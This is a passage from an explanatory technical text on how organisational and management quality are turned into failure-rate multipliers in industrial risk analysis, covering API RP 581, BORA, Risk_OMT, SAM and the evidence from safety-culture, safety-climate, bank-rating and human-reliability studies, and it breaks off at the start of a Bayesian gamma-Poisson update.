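The generic frequency is the industry's figure for that type of equipment. The damage factor adjusts it for the condition of the particular item, and covers eight mechanisms such as thinning and stress corrosion cracking. It changes with time in service and with how good the inspections have been at measuring the damage. The management systems factor is the organisational multiplier. It is the same for every item on the site, and it comes from an audit score p, expressed as a percentage:

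management systems factor = 10^(1 − 0.02 × p)

A score of 0 gives a multiplier of 10, a score of 50 gives 1 and a score of 100 gives 0.1. Lowering the score by 15 points roughly doubles the failure rate, and raising it by 15 roughly halves it. The operator's score of 35 gives a multiplier of 10^0.3, or 2.0. Because the ratings add in the exponent, their effects on the rate multiply. Maintenance contributes a factor of 1.74, procedures 1.10, drills 1.05 and training exactly 1.

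ReliaSoft's *Defining the Management Score*, a help page for another inspection program, describes an audit of this kind. It has 101 questions of 13 types, on subjects from plant management to engineering, and a maximum of 1,000 points. The points available for a question serve as its weight. Users who cannot or do not want to carry out the audit may assume a score of 500. The formula above would convert that score to a multiplier of 1, so an operator that expects a score below 500 would do better to skip the audit.

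A multiplier that applies equally to everything on a site cannot change which vessel most needs inspecting, but it matters when an analyst compares sites or when a site has a limit on acceptable risk. Cenosco's software finds the date on which the calculated risk will pass the limit and schedules the inspection accordingly, so a lower audit score brings inspections forward.

Cenosco offers no accident data to support the range from 0.1 to 10, and the round numbers look more like a judgement than a fit to data. The range is at least plausible. In *Organizational Factors in PRA* (2019), Peters, Morrow and colleagues, mostly staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared how often motor-operated valves failed to open or close at four nuclear plants. The industry had 554 failures in 725,900 attempts. One plant had 14 in 3,844, nearly five times the industry's rate, and another had one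 in 11,639, about a ninth of the industry's rate. Peters and her colleagues warn that plants report failures voluntarily, so some of the variation may reflect differences in reporting.

The formula also does not guarantee that multipliers average 1 across the industry, as they must if the generic rate is right. Suppose scores follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 15. A site 15 points below the centre has a multiplier of 2 and a site 15 points above it has 0.5, so the two average 1.25. Over the whole curve the average is 1.27, so the method would predict 27% more failures than the industry has. An analyst can correct this by dividing every multiplier by the average, but only if enough sites have been audited to know that average.

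This method may also double count inspection, because good inspection improves the audit score and also affects the damage factor. Poor inspection at a refinery may therefore raise its estimated probability of failure twice.

Kaley (2025), one of the method's developers, calls for its retirement in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*. She recalls that the joint industry project behind it began in the early 1990s, when companies prioritised inspections only by the condition of the equipment. The group thought the computers of the time could not handle a fully quantitative method, so it built simplified estimates of failure rates and consequences. Kaley credits the result with greatly reducing leaks over thirty years. But unexpected leaks continue, companies are still under pressure to cut costs, and engineers now have far more data and AI models that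 can use it. She wants the API committee to put its effort into a fully quantitative successor.

Most of the engineers who commented on her article thanked her or agreed. The best argument on the other side is that, by her own account, companies around the world are still adopting the method. The method has also kept changing, with a third and a fourth edition since 2008.

None of Kaley's reasons is specific to the management factor, and more data would help that factor less than the others. Thousands of thickness readings from one refinery can show how fast its pipes corrode, but because they were all taken under one management, they cannot show what a different management would have done. To measure that, analysts need audits and failure records from many differently run sites.

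### BORA: grades, weights and limits

Norwegian researchers began a project in 2003 on oil and gas leaks from offshore platforms. Their method, Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis (BORA), gives each event in the model its own multiplier instead of applying one to the whole platform. *Operational Risk Analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007) sorts the causes of leaks into six groups, such as technical degradation and maintenance errors that cause a leak later. For each cause, it lists the barriers that should stop it from becoming a leak and the ways each barrier can fail. The average frequencies come mainly from investigations of leaks reported to the Norwegian regulator between 2002 and 2005.

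BORA measures exposure in jobs, so the frequency of an error is the number of jobs per year times the chance of the error in each job.

Analysts then pick the factors that affect each event from a list of thirty, including competence, fatigue, time pressure and work permits. A platform gets a grade for each factor, from A for the best standard in the industry through C for the average to F for the worst practice. The weights come from workshops. Participants first judge each factor's importance alone, then discuss it and agree on a value of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2. One event they weighted was the failure to carry out a planned check by an independent inspector. Work practice got 10, supervision 6, communication 4 and time pressure 2. Dividing by the total of 22 gives weights of 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. The formula is

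revised probability = average probability × Σ wᵢQᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of factor i and Qᵢ is a number that depends on its grade. A grade of C gives a Q of 1. For A and F, experts judge the lowest and highest probability that the event could have on any platform, and the analyst divides each by the average. The other grades lie on straight lines between these points.

| Grade | Q if the limits are half and twice the average | Q if the limits are a tenth and ten times the average |
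|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1.33 | 4 |
| E | 1.67 | 7 |
| F | 2 | 10 |

A platform might get a D for work practice, a C for supervision, a B for communication and an E for time pressure. The inspector's check is then 17% more likely than average to be missing with the narrow limits, and 2.8 times as likely as average with the wide ones. The grades are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the experts' opinion about the limits.

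The straight lines also make weaknesses count for more than strengths. With the wide limits, a D quadruples Q, even though BORA defines it as only slightly worse than average, while a B reduces Q by slightly less than half. A platform with half the weight on B ratings and half on D ratings therefore gets a multiplier of 2.3, whereas equal steps up and down cancel out on the API's logarithmic scale. Converting the operator's four ratings with BORA's straight lines gives a multiplier of 3.7 with the wide limits and 1.3 with the narrow ones, compared with 2.0 from the API formula.

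Whether good training makes up for neglected maintenance depends on the type of failure. It may help a great deal when a small leak grows slowly, but very little when a corroded pipe bursts without warning. BORA can allow for this because each event has its own weights and limits. This requires many judgements, and Haugen and colleagues could not hold enough workshops to cover every type of event, so they concentrated on the ones that cause most leaks.

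### Risk_OMT: management acts through working conditions

BORA puts all its factors on one level and treats the grades as exact. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011) describes a successor that uses two levels and treats the grades as uncertain. The lower level consists of working conditions that affect a job directly, such as time pressure or the quality of technical documents. The upper level consists of areas of management, such as the management of tasks or of information. In this model, management affects the probability of an error only through the working conditions.

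The model treats a grade as an imperfect reading of the true condition, much like a reading from a cheap thermometer. It places the grades on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), with A at 1/12, C at 5/12 and F at 11/12. Suppose auditors give a platform a C for time pressure but an E for the management of tasks. If the state of management is known, Vatn's equations reduce to a weighted average:

expected condition = (m × p + n × s) ÷ (m + n)

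m = p(1 − p) ÷ V₁ − 1 and n = s(1 − s) ÷ V₂

Here p is the state of management and s is the grade for the working condition. V₁ is the variance of the true working condition when management is in a given state, and V₂ is the variance of auditors' grades around the truth. Vatn's "medium" value for V₁ is 0.01, and when nothing better is available, he sets V₂ at a quarter of V₁. With p = 0.75 for the E and s = 0.417 for the C, m is about 18 and n is about 97. The expected condition is then 0.47, nearly a third of the way from C to D. If the auditors' grades were noisier, with V₂ also 0.01, it would be 0.56, almost a D. Moving the estimate towards the management grade is reasonable, because workers on a badly managed platform who report average time pressure may just have had a quiet month.

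Vatn recommends a logarithmic scale between the best and worst probabilities when they are far apart, which avoids the lopsidedness of BORA's straight lines. He also explains how to estimate the weights and limits from data. For each platform and period, the analyst records the grades, the number of maintenance jobs and the number that went wrong, and fits

ln(probability of an error) = b₀ + Σ bⱼsⱼ

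The relative size of each bⱼ gives the weight of factor j, and the sum of the bⱼ gives the logarithm of the ratio between the worst and best probabilities. This could replace much of the expert judgement for common errors such as badly tightened bolts, but not for evacuations, which are too rare. Even for common errors, the grades alone cannot separate V₁ from V₂, because both appear as the same scatter between the management grade and the working-condition grade. The assumption of a quarter is used to separate them.

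### Weaknesses that come together

A common objection to all these schemes is that organisational factors are not independent. A company that neglects maintenance is likely to neglect training as well. This correlation spreads operators' overall scores further apart. If each of four equally weighted ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points and the ratings are unrelated, the worst 5% of operators have API multipliers above 2.1. If all four always move together, the worst 5% have multipliers above 4.6. The higher figure is right if these are separate weaknesses that tend to occur in the same companies, but not if the auditors have measured one weakness four times.

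Bad conditions may also be worse in combination than their separate effects suggest, so Vatn adds an extra term for selected pairs or trios of factors. The term applies only when every factor in the group is worse than average, and it reaches its full size when all are graded F. Combinations of good conditions get no matching reduction, so the model's estimates tend to be cautious.

More seriously, the same organisation can make several defences fail at once. Suppose a planner makes a mistake in one job in 100, and the colleague who checks the plan misses one mistake in 100. If the two are independent, a mistake gets past both in one job in 10,000. Vatn adds a chance that the second person fails because the first did. This chance starts at 5% and rises or falls with how close together in time the tasks are, whether the same crew does both, how much stress there is and how complex the work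 is. At 5%, mistakes get past both people in about six jobs in 10,000. The most unfavourable combination raises the chance to 90%, which gives 91 jobs in 10,000. Simply doubling each person's error rate would give four in 10,000.

Vatn's weights for these conditions are rough. He reports that studies differ on which conditions matter and how much, and he chose weaker effects than those in the literature because he was modelling what happens before a leak rather than the response to one.

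### SAM: from policy to person to accident

The System-Action-Management (SAM) approach calculates the effect of management instead of reading it off a scale. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) starts with a risk model of the physical system, adds the decisions and actions of the people who affect it, and then links those to incentives, training, procedures and staff selection. Three of its models describe how someone forms an intention: by rational choice, by choice with limited rationality, or by following a rule. A fourth describes how well the person carries it out. Paté-Cornell and Murphy drew the approach from studies of the Piper Alpha oil platform accident, the space shuttle's heat shield and anaesthesia.

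The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates the chain with a ship that loses power and runs aground. A tight budget leads to poor maintenance, which makes the loss of power more likely. Personnel policy determines the crew's skill, which affects whether they can control the drifting ship. The appendix also rejects the rule of thumb that human error causes 80% of the risk. The share varies widely between systems, and using the rule can lead an analyst to count a maintenance error twice, as human error and as the technical failure it caused.

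The anaesthesia study shows the arithmetic in full. Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues (1996), in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, estimated the risk of death or severe brain damage for healthy patients in modern Western hospitals. They considered seven events that can start an accident, such as a disconnected breathing tube, and ten states that an anaesthetist might be in. For each event they modelled a race, in steps of five seconds, between the patient's decline and the anaesthetist's efforts to notice, diagnose and correct the problem. Their equation is

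P(accident | policy) = Σ P(state | policy) × P(event | state) × P(accident | event and state)

with the sum taken over all states and events. Four of the ten states were:

| State of the anaesthetist | Share of operations | Accidents per million operations | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 53% | 7 | 5% |
| Fatigued | 10% | 86 | 12% |
| Experienced but poorly trained | 12% | 134 | 23% |
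| Trainee without enough supervision | 4% | 490 | 28% |

The risk across all ten states is 71 accidents per million. A hospital's multiplier is the risk from its own mix of states divided by 71. If trainees lacked supervision in 12% of a hospital's operations instead of 4%, and anaesthetists with no problem did correspondingly fewer, its risk would be 110 per million and its multiplier would be 1.5.

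The model can also compare policies, which a total audit score cannot do. Retesting every anaesthetist every three years would cut the risk by 29%, and halving the number of poorly supervised trainees would cut it by 14%. Random drug tests would cut it by only 1%, although the researchers initially regarded substance abuse as a primary concern.

Most of the inputs are again expert judgements. The frequencies of most of the starting events come from an Australian database of voluntary reports, but experts had to estimate what share of incidents doctors report, and usually said about a tenth. The estimates of each state's effect came mainly from two doctors, one of them a co-author. They judged an unsupervised trainee ten times as likely as the average anaesthetist to put the breathing tube into the oesophagus. Experts from the Australian study did not fully agree with a value that high, and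 the result for supervision depends heavily on it.

Paté-Cornell and colleagues scaled the multipliers so that the average over all anaesthetists matched the overall rate, a condition that the API formula does not guarantee. Their total agrees with published accident statistics, but this is weak support because they had revisited the expert estimates to make the total consistent with those statistics. The total could also be correct even if the risk is wrongly divided between fatigue, training and supervision. The model assumes that each anaesthetist has at most one problem and that policies affect patients only through the anaesthetist's state, so it leaves out, for example, how pressure to get through more operations affects an anaesthetist who has none of these problems.

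Building this kind of model for the operator would require tracing every route from a management decision to an evacuation. That work may be worthwhile for a company choosing between safety measures, but it would be hard to justify for an insurer or regulator comparing forty operators.

### Accidents that the multiplier leaves out

Peters and colleagues call the adjustment of existing probabilities "twisting knobs". They accept that it can represent many organisational effects, but ask whether some organisations have fundamentally different accidents. They suggest looking at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for examples. At Chernobyl the operators had disabled safety systems to run a test, and applying a multiplier to a pump's failure rate would not have added that decision to a risk model.

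Suppose one of the operator's managers keeps extra cylinders in a rented shed that has no gas detectors. The chain of events behind the generic rate doesn't include the shed, so a multiplier of 10 would leave the shed's contribution at zero.

How much this matters depends on where the generic rate came from. A count of accidents includes every route by which they happened, even strange ones, but a chain can leave some out. Peters and her co-authors propose looking for missing routes by working backwards from the accident and by studying past events, though neither method can guarantee a complete list.

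Even with a complete count, bad management may increase accidents by the unusual routes much more than accidents by the ordinary ones. Suppose the unusual routes cause 10% of accidents at typical sites, and a badly run operator has twice the usual rate of ordinary accidents but 50 times the usual rate of unusual ones. Its true multiplier is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 6.8. An audit that measured only maintenance and training might well produce a multiplier of 2. This is a reason to put a wide upper range on the multiplier, and to treat an operator that has bypassed its own safeguards as a separate case whatever its score.

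Peters and her colleagues also list cases in which a good trait may have had a bad effect. At Blayais in France in 1999, caution about the millennium computer bug led to a non-standard shutdown. At the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin in 2000, concern for a worker's safety led to a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown). Auditors would normally reward both attitudes, but the shutdowns had uncertain effects on the public's risk. A scheme in which every extra point lowers the failure rate cannot represent such cases.

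### The operator's multiplier and prior

The analyst uses the API formula, which turns the score of 35 into a multiplier of 2.0. The formula was meant for leaks from refinery equipment, so applying it to evacuations around chemical sites is a further assumption. The analyst therefore gives the multiplier an error factor of 3, which gives a 90% range of 0.67 to 6.

On the API scale, an error factor of 3 is the same as being unsure of the score by 24 points either way. If two audit teams typically differ by up to 10 points, that accounts for an error factor of about 1.6. The remaining uncertainty, an error factor of about 2.7, allows for the formula being wrong. The range includes the multipliers of 1.3 and 3.7 that BORA's straight lines gave for the same ratings. It also includes 1, and there is about a 15% chance that the operator is no worse than typical.

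With both uncertainties lognormal and independent, the medians multiply and the squares of the σ values add:

median = 0.002 × 2.0 = 0.004 per site-year

σ = √(0.98² + 0.67²) = 1.18

error factor = exp(1.645 × 1.18) = 7.0

| Serious failures per site-year | Typical site | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| Median | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 95th percentile | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| Mean | 0.0032 | 0.0081 |

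The operator's column is its prior distribution. Averaging over it gives about a 26% chance of at least one serious failure in the next 50 site-years, compared with 13.5% for five typical sites.

The median has doubled, but the mean has risen by a factor of 2.5 because uncertainty about the multiplier has widened the distribution. A more precise audit with the same score would have given a lower mean. An operator might fairly object that the mean reflects the auditors' uncertainty as well as its own maintenance, so the analyst should report the median alongside the mean.

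The errors in the generic rate and the multiplier may also be correlated. If releases depend on maintenance more than engineers believe, the experts may have set the generic rate too low and the auditors may have underestimated the effect of a bad score. If the correlation were 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the error factor would be nearly 11 and the mean 0.011.

The auditors should not see the operator's accident record before they give their ratings. If eight years without a serious failure made them more generous, the score would already reflect the clean record, and the analyst would count it twice by using it again in Bayes' rule.

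## Whether organisational indicators predict failures

The operator's multiplier of 2.0 came from the API formula, whose handbook gives no accident data to support it. To test such a formula, researchers would have to score many organisations, wait some years and count the serious failures at each. Serious failures are too rare for that, so most researchers count lesser events, such as injuries or unplanned shutdowns.

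Studies of whether safety scores predict failures usually report the result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If higher scores mean better safety, a useful indicator should correlate negatively with failures. The square of r is the share of the variation in failures that the scores account for. With a correlation of −0.3, the scores account for 9% of the variation, and the rest is due to other factors, including luck.

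### A survey of American nuclear plants

One of the largest tests covers almost every nuclear power site in the United States. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a survey from the summer of 2010, in which 2,876 people at 63 sites rated sixty statements about safety at their plant on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that nuclear safety takes priority over production. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owns the survey data. They compared each site's average rating with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Eight of the eleven were:

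| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings blamed on human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Inspection findings blamed on failure to find and fix problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
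| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The 2011 figures matter more for forecasting because the survey came first. The correlations for all eleven measures range from −0.12 to −0.45, with a median of −0.27, and seven are statistically significant. Each is imprecise because the sample has only 63 sites. For a correlation of −0.27, the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to −0.49.

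Even the 2011 correlations may overstate what the survey adds. Employees knew how their plant had been doing when they filled it in, and a plant with a bad 2010 was probably more likely to have a bad 2011. Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey predicted 2011 better than the 2010 record alone. If it did not, an analyst who applied a multiplier from the survey and then updated on the plant's record would count much of the same information twice.

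The survey's separate parts are less reliable than the total. Ratings of training correlated at −0.46 with reactor shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 with those in 2011. Morrow and colleagues also combined the survey's nine parts into one prediction, which accounted for 20% of the variation in shutdowns in 2011, compared with the 15% or so that nine random numbers per site would account for on average. The combined prediction accounted for 48% of the variation in complaints to the regulator. But most of those complaints come from the workforce that filled in the survey, so the result may mean only that unhappy employees say so in both places.

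None of the eleven measures tracks serious accidents. Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that a single survey cannot show whether safety culture causes good performance.

### Safety climate and injuries

Psychologists have studied many more workplaces by measuring safety climate, which means employees' perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. Several meta-analyses pool the results. Morrow and colleagues cite one of them, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), which found an average correlation of −0.39 across six studies between organisations' safety climate and their accidents and injuries.

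Many of the pooled studies measured safety climate after the injuries had happened. An injury can change what employees think of their employer, so these studies can't show that climate predicts injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) analysed the two directions separately. Across 11 results covering 448 work groups and workplaces, climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. The correlation between injuries and later climate was slightly stronger, at −0.29.

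Beus and his colleagues estimated that the true correlation varies widely around this average, from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a better climate may go with slightly more injuries. The most consistent predictor was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range of −0.41 to −0.18. Better ratings of safety procedures went with more injuries, with a correlation of 0.19, although this rests on only 96 groups and could be chance. The result still casts some doubt on audits that give many points for paperwork.

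Individual workers' perceptions of safety climate predict accidents even more weakly. In *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018) found a correlation of −0.14 with accidents and injuries among 29,003 workers in 47 samples. The correlation was about 0.13 closer to zero when researchers had measured climate before accidents and injuries, a difference almost as large as the average correlation. Climate correlated much more strongly with safe behaviour (0.49), but workers often report both in the same questionnaire.

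Injury counts may also be too low. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries, sometimes because they fear punishment. If that fear is greatest at badly run sites, official figures make those sites look safer than they are and weaken the measured correlation.

### Audits, injuries and major accidents

An audit by trained assessors might predict failures better than a questionnaire, but the evidence on audits comes from very few sites. Williams and Hurst compared two chlorine stores and predicted a twofold difference in risk. They fed the two audit factors into a risk model and calculated how far from each store a person's yearly risk would fall to one in 100,000. The distance was 290 metres at the better-managed store and 400 metres at the other, so building restrictions would cover nearly twice as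 much land around the second store.

A later, larger study, *Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety* (Hurst et al., 1996), compared audit and attitude survey scores with accident data at six major hazard sites in four European countries. Six sites is still a very small sample, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

Comparisons like these use injuries as a proxy for major accidents. Williams and Hurst justified this with the Heinrich triangle, the idea that an organisation has many minor accidents for each serious one, so the minor ones give some indication of the serious ones. The best-known counterexample is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, and the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion,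 concluded that this rate had misled BP about the risk of a major accident. The explosion began when operators overfilled a distillation tower, and precautions that prevent many personal injuries, such as handrails and safety boots, don't prevent that kind of error.

The nuclear survey fits this pattern. Of the eleven measures, only workplace accidents had no significant correlation with the overall survey score in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that the accident rate is less relevant to a plant's safety culture than measures of how the plant itself runs. An auditor of the operator's chemical sites would likewise learn more from overdue valve tests than from minor injuries.

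Investigators of Texas City and several later disasters, including Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, named a poor safety culture as one of the causes. Their reports are not enough to estimate a multiplier, because they cover only organisations that had accidents. Suppose investigators find a weak culture at eight of every ten sites that had a major accident. If they would also find one at eight of every ten sites without an accident, a weak culture predicts nothing. If they would find one at only two in ten, sites with a weak culture have about 16 times the accident rate of the others. Investigators also know about the accident when they judge the culture, which makes them more likely to find fault with it.

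### Bank examiners' ratings

Banks fail more often than reactors or chlorine stores, and supervisors have rated them for decades. American examiners visit a bank and give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each of these six areas has its own rating, so researchers can check the management rating on its own.

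Gaul and Jones (2021) found that, from 1984 to 2020, both the overall rating and the management rating predicted later performance and measures of risk. *The contribution of on-site examination ratings*, a working paper on how long banks survive, reports that ratings also help to explain failure. A downgrade raised the probability of failure more for a bank whose rating was already weak. The same pattern would appear if every downgrade multiplied the failure rate by the same amount, since doubling a high rate adds more to the probability than doubling a low one.

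This is encouraging for organisational ratings, but a CAMELS rating covers much more than organisation. Low capital directly measures how close a bank is to failing, so it is more like a thin pipe wall than a poor training programme. Examiners also see the accounts before they judge the managers, so the management rating may partly repeat the financial ratings.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) compared them with a statistical model that used only published accounts. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, the model usually predicted survival better. Beus and colleagues found that the correlation between safety climate and injuries also weakened as the follow-up period got longer. Most of their studies followed workplaces for less than about a year. For a ten-year forecast, the operator's analyst should therefore either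 repeat the audit or move the multiplier gradually back towards 1.

### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance that a worker makes a particular error, is the most similar method to the two-level method that has been properly tested. Like the two-level method, it starts with a generic figure and multiplies it by factors for local conditions. Researchers can check its predictions by watching people work in a simulator.

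Jerry Williams's HEART uses the formula

error probability = nominal probability × Π [(mᵢ − 1) × aᵢ + 1]

Here mᵢ is the largest effect that condition i can have, which the method supplies, and aᵢ is the share of that effect that the assessor thinks applies, from 0 to 1. Π denotes the product of the terms for all the conditions. For a worker who follows a procedure, with some checking, to return a system to its normal state, the nominal probability of error is 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11 and inexperience by up to 3. An assessor who chooses shares of 0.4 for time and 0.5 for inexperience gets multipliers of 5 and 2, and an error probability of 0.03. A second assessor who chooses 0.8 and 1 gets 0.081. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.7 even though the assessors agree about the task and what is wrong with the conditions.

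SPAR-H, developed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, assigns a nominal probability of 0.01 to a mistake in diagnosing a problem and 0.001 to a mistake in carrying out an action. Eight factors raise or lower these probabilities. One of them, work processes, is close to the organisational multiplier. A rating of "poor" doubles the probability of a mistaken diagnosis and multiplies that of a mistaken action by 5. If three or more factors are worse than normal, a correction keeps the result below 1. For example, a nominal probability of 0.01 and factors that multiply to 100 give a corrected probability of 0.50.

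Neither method explains how management produces bad working conditions. Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues (2019) make this criticism of human reliability analysis in general in *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*. They argue that it treats organisational factors in the abstract and may therefore underestimate the risk of human error.

Barry Kirwan tested HEART and two similar methods in the 1990s with 30 British assessors, who estimated error probabilities whose true values he knew. The estimates of 23 assessors correlated significantly with the true values. About 72% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% were within a factor of three. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these percentages correspond to an error factor of roughly 35.

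Two later benchmark studies, one international and one American, used reactor crews. In the international study, teams of analysts predicted, without seeing the results, how crews would cope with simulated emergencies at the Halden research centre in Norway. The teams predicted moderately well which actions the crews would find hard, but their probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. These results did not show whether the differences came from the methods or from the people using them. In the American study, more than one team used the same method, and their answers could still differ considerably, largely because they had analysed the task differently.

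Accuracy was hard to measure in both studies because most crews succeed at most tasks. One set of Norwegian simulations had fourteen crews. If all fourteen succeed at an action, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 19%, so the result doesn't show whether an estimate of 10% or 0.1% is more accurate.

These analysts had an easier job than the operator's auditors. They knew exactly which action to assess and could study the procedure that the crew would follow. The outcome was also clear, because the crew either completed the procedure or did not. Even so, the analysts were better at ranking actions than at giving probabilities. This is a good reason to have two teams audit the operator separately, and to trust a ranking of forty operators more than any one operator's multiplier.

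### How large a multiplier the evidence supports

To convert a correlation into a multiplier, we also need to know how much failure rates differ between organisations. If all organisations had nearly the same rate, even a perfect indicator would justify only multipliers close to 1.

Suppose the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve across organisations, with standard deviation s. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an organisation's score is worse than average, and let r be the correlation between worse scores and higher log rates, so that r is now positive. The best prediction of the organisation's log rate is then r × s × z above the average. Converting from logarithms back to rates gives

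justified multiplier = exp(r × s × z)

For an organisation one standard deviation worse than average (s = 1), the multiplier is 1.35 if r is 0.3 and 1.82 if r is 0.6.

| | s = 0.7 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3, one standard deviation worse | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| r = 0.6, one standard deviation worse | 1.52 | 1.82 | 2.46 |
| r = 0.3, worst 1% of organisations | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
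| r = 0.6, worst 1% of organisations | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.1 |

These multipliers compare an organisation with the median one. A generic rate from industry-wide accident counts is an average, which the worst organisations pull above the median. Multipliers for such a rate should be smaller, exp(r × s × z − r² × s² ÷ 2), so that they average 1. For one standard deviation and s = 1, this gives 1.29 and 1.52 instead of 1.35 and 1.82.

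Nobody has measured s for serious failures, but records of component failures give a rough idea. In data from Peters and colleagues, standby turbine-driven pumps failed to start 144 times in 26,582 attempts across the American nuclear industry. One plant had 8 failures in 244 attempts, six times the industry's rate, and another had none in 1,413, where an average plant would have had about eight. If the plants with the highest and lowest rates for pumps and valves are the extremes among about sixty sites, s is between 0.7 and 1. Chance and differences in reporting probably account for some of the variation between plants.

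The published schemes allow much larger multipliers, up to 10 on the API scale and 100 on the MANAGER scale. With r = 0.3 and s = 1, an organisation would have to be 7.7 standard deviations worse than average to justify a multiplier of 10, and probably no such organisation exists. Even with r = 0.6, it would have to be 3.8 standard deviations worse, and about one organisation in 14,000 is that bad.

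The operator's score of 35 is 15 points below average. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example of the API scale, the operator is one standard deviation worse than average. A correlation of r = 0.3 would then justify a multiplier of 1.35 instead of 2.0. A multiplier of 2.0 would need an r of about 0.7 with s = 1, and none of the studies above found an average correlation that strong.

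Counts of rare events are mostly luck, so defenders of larger multipliers can reply that the observed correlations are too low. Suppose the true correlation, r, is 0.6 and s is 1. If organisations average one event each during the study, their scores will have a correlation of only 0.36 with their event counts. If they average one event for every ten organisations, it falls to 0.18. An observed correlation of 0.3 could therefore come from a true one of 0.6.

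But luck also makes organisations look more different than they are, so an analyst who corrects r upwards must also correct s downwards. In 2010, the nuclear sites averaged 1.05 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, with a standard deviation of 1.27. If every site had the same underlying rate, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.02. Removing the effect of luck leaves an s of about 0.6.

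The analyst can avoid both corrections by asking how many more events the worse-scoring sites had. A site one standard deviation worse on the survey had on average 0.37 × 1.27 = 0.47 more shutdowns in 2010 than the typical 1.05, which is a multiplier of 1.45. Luck lowers the correlation and raises the standard deviation in the same proportion, so it cancels out when the two are multiplied. The same calculation for the year after the survey, using the figures that Morrow and colleagues report, gives:

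| Measure in 2011 | Correlation (sign reversed) | Average | Standard deviation | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings blamed on human performance | 0.12 | 6.86 | 4.28 | 1.07 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Findings blamed on failure to find and fix problems | 0.27 | 2.88 | 2.73 | 1.26 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | 0.36 | 4.08 | 3.55 | 1.31 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | 0.31 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.34 |
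| Recurring problems that a site was slow to correct | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.73 |

Five of the six multipliers are below 1.35. The sixth is higher, but it is also the least certain because it is for the rarest event, which occurred about once for every four sites.

Meta-analysts often correct correlations for error in the survey itself, as Beus and colleagues did when they reported −0.24 instead of the −0.22 they had observed. The corrected figure is useful to a researcher who wants to know how closely climate and injuries are related. An analyst has only the imperfect survey score, so they should use the uncorrected figure.

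There are better reasons to think the operator's true multiplier could be larger. American nuclear sites all answer to one strict regulator and probably differ less than chemical operators do. Management may also affect serious accidents more than it affects shutdowns and complaints, especially where an organisation has bypassed its own safeguards. Neither point has been measured, so they justify a wide range around the multiplier more than a higher central value.

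The range should be wider than the one the operator's analyst chose. Once the score is known, the remaining standard deviation of the log rate is s × √(1 − r²). With r = 0.3 and s = 1 this is 0.95, which is an error factor of 4.8. Without the audit it would be 5.2, so the audit removes very little of the uncertainty. The analyst gave the multiplier of 2.0 an error factor of 3, which would be reasonable only if the audit were much better at predicting failures or if operators differed less.

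Replacing 2.0 with 1.35, and the error factor of 3 with 4.8, lowers the operator's median rate from 0.004 to 0.0027 serious failures per site-year. The chance of at least one serious failure in the next 50 site-years falls only from 26% to 21%, because the wider range gives more weight to very high rates. The analyst keeps 2.0 for the main calculation because its range of 0.67 to 6 includes 1.35, and reports the 21% alongside the 26%.

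## Updating on the organisation's own record

The prior for the operator's failure rate has a median of 0.004 serious failures per site-year and a mean of 0.0081. It is based only on the expert panel and the audit, so the analyst can use the 40 site-years without a serious failure as new evidence. The earlier update took a few lines of arithmetic because there were only two hypotheses, "typical" and "badly run". This prior covers every possible rate, so updating it requires either a convenient formula or a computer.

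### The gamma-Poisson update

The convenient formula comes from describing the failure rate with a gamma distribution. Its density at a rate λ is proportional to

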